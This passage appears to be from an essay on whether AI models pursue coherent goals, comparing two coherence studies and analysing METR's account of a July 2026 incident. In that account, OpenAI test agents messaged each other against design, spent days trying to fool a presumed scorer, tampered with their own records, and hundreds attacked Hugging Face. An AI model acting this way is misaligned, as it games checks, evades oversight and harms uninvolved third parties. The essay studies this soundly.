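This suggests that a predictor doesn't become a reliable optimiser just because it has learned to imitate one. Small errors lead it to positions that the recorded journeys seldom reached, where its next prediction is worse. But the networks were tiny. The goal was also in the training data, so the experiment couldn't reveal a goal that nobody had put there.

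Hägele and colleagues give a more general reason to expect incoherence. A language model generating text is a dynamical system, meaning that its state keeps changing according to a rule, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed quantity. This is another counting argument, and it has the same fault that Belrose and Pope found in the pessimists' version.

Their other, sounder reason is that random errors add up over a long task unless something corrects them. When they averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of attempts, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group. An agent often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again, but it can check its work.

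### Why both trends can be true

The two studies seem to disagree about whether capable models are coherent, but they measured different things.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Hägele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two outcomes | Solve a problem, often at length |
| Standard of comparison | The model's other choices | The right answer |
| Variation between repeats | Part of the fitted utilities | Counts as incoherence |
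| Trend with capability | Choices fit one scale better | Lower incoherence on easy tasks, level or higher on hard ones |

Suppose a model picks x over y in 70 per cent of attempts. This behaviour looks orderly in one study because a pair of bell curves can fit it perfectly. If x is the right answer, the same behaviour looks erratic in the other study. Scoring each attempt 1 for x and 0 for y gives a bias² of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so the incoherence, which is variance as a share of total error, is 70 per cent.

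Step 2 requires preferences about the future that keep guiding the system through a long series of actions, which is more than either study measured. If a model chooses x 70 per cent of the time and makes ten independent choices, it will choose x every time in only about 3 per cent of such runs. Its average preference would be clear, but would poorly predict what the model did in a project where each step depended on the last.

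Hägele and colleagues came closest to testing preferences of this kind by asking models open questions about topics such as self-preservation. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 answered differently on nearly every attempt. Across such questions, answers varied more when the models reasoned for longer. However, the study measured variation as the distance between numerical summaries of the answers, so two refusals in different words would count as varied even if the underlying attitude was the same.

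Hägele and colleagues also qualify their optimism, because they believe the tasks they chose had well-specified goals. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, most errors of more capable models would come from consistently pursuing it. In an incident that summer, agents pursued a passing score using methods their instructions prohibited.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each instructed to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and described what happened in *Brief independent investigation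 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days.

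Within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking into anything. But they reasoned as if an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, including tampering with their own records. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for clues. METR judged that their main motive for the attack seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so they could have passed by handing in what they already had.

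About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test. METR's account also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes made mistakes.

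### Whether the agents had a proxy goal

When one route to a passing score closed, the agents kept trying others, some of which they had to invent. This is one sign that they were pursuing a goal, since a mere habit would not adapt this way. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. The goal "get the scorer to accept the result" predicts this behaviour much better than "carry out the assigned task" does.

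A passing score is less clearly the kind of proxy goal that the pessimists describe, because it is very close to what reinforcement learning rewards. The incident therefore resembles the experiments on cheating more than it resembles Yudkowsky's pseudo-humans. But a familiar goal can still do harm. Here, pursuing a test score led agents to seek access to another company's systems, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

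Seeking a high score for themselves can't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others useful information. METR reports that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". There are simpler explanations for this than a second stray drive. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Other agents also pressed them to volunteer, and some of those that did had seen the illegitimate answer and already expected to fail. One agent, however, dropped a risky experiment after estimating that it had more than a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its own task and less than a 5 per cent chance of helping.

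The agents could also have been continuing a story. Once the shared messages described a team with leaders, assignments and a common enemy, a member of that team would help it. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR counted as active beforehand joined the attack. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, an online posting of the report, quotes one that refused because it judged another agent's activity malicious. A fixed goal in the parameters would have to allow for that refusal. Researchers could learn more by replaying the same situation with different messages on the board, such as some from agents urging everyone to stop and report the problem.

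The incident gives evidence for both sides of the question about coherence. The agents raised false alarms, accidentally impersonated one another and fought an imaginary opponent for days. But they also got deep into a real company's systems. Much of their persistence came from the shared messages rather than from any single agent. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, and that agent then directed hundreds of others. In this way, a group can keep pursuing an aim even if its members are erratic. This supports Jakub's view that influence is what to watch.

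### What prediction contributed

Predictive training presumably gave the agents much of their knowledge of software and their ability to write to one another in a shared shorthand. The source of their determination to pass is less clear. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to examine this, among other questions, including whether particular runs of reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour.

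Reinforcement learning is the more likely source of such drives, as Byrnes would expect. Predictive training on recorded text never gives a network a scorer it could fool. Hägele and colleagues go further, stating that language models aren't optimisers before reinforcement learning. They offer this as background, though, and their experiments on released models don't test it.

A base model could still behave similarly if someone set it up as an agent. Given a prompt full of messages from agents planning an attack, it might well write the next one, because that is how such a text would continue. Public accounts of the incident may also enter later training data and make such continuations more likely. But the base model would be continuing a role set by its prompt, whereas the agents at OpenAI began with an ordinary task and instructions not to cheat.

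A fairer comparison would give the same network the same test before and after reinforcement learning. If the base model attempted the impossible tasks, failed and reported its failure, then the later training probably caused the cheating. If the base model became incoherent after an hour, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might lack the skill to cheat rather than the inclination. The questionnaire of Mazeika and colleagues would be easier to adapt. Researchers could apply the change-of-speaker test by asking a base model to answer as a nurse, a general, a miser and a machine, then looking for outcomes that it ranked higher than real people in each of those roles do.

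Neither test would reveal what a far more capable system would prefer. More capability could remove a visible fault without removing the motive behind it. An agent with the same motive but a better understanding of the July test would have realised that nobody was checking its record, handed in the illegitimate proof within hours and left Hugging Face alone. A more capable agent might also have found honest solutions to more of the solvable tasks and had less reason to cheat. Trends from questionnaires are no easier to extend. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had no prospect of bringing about any of the outcomes they ranked, so none of the answers came from a system that could actually choose between those outcomes.
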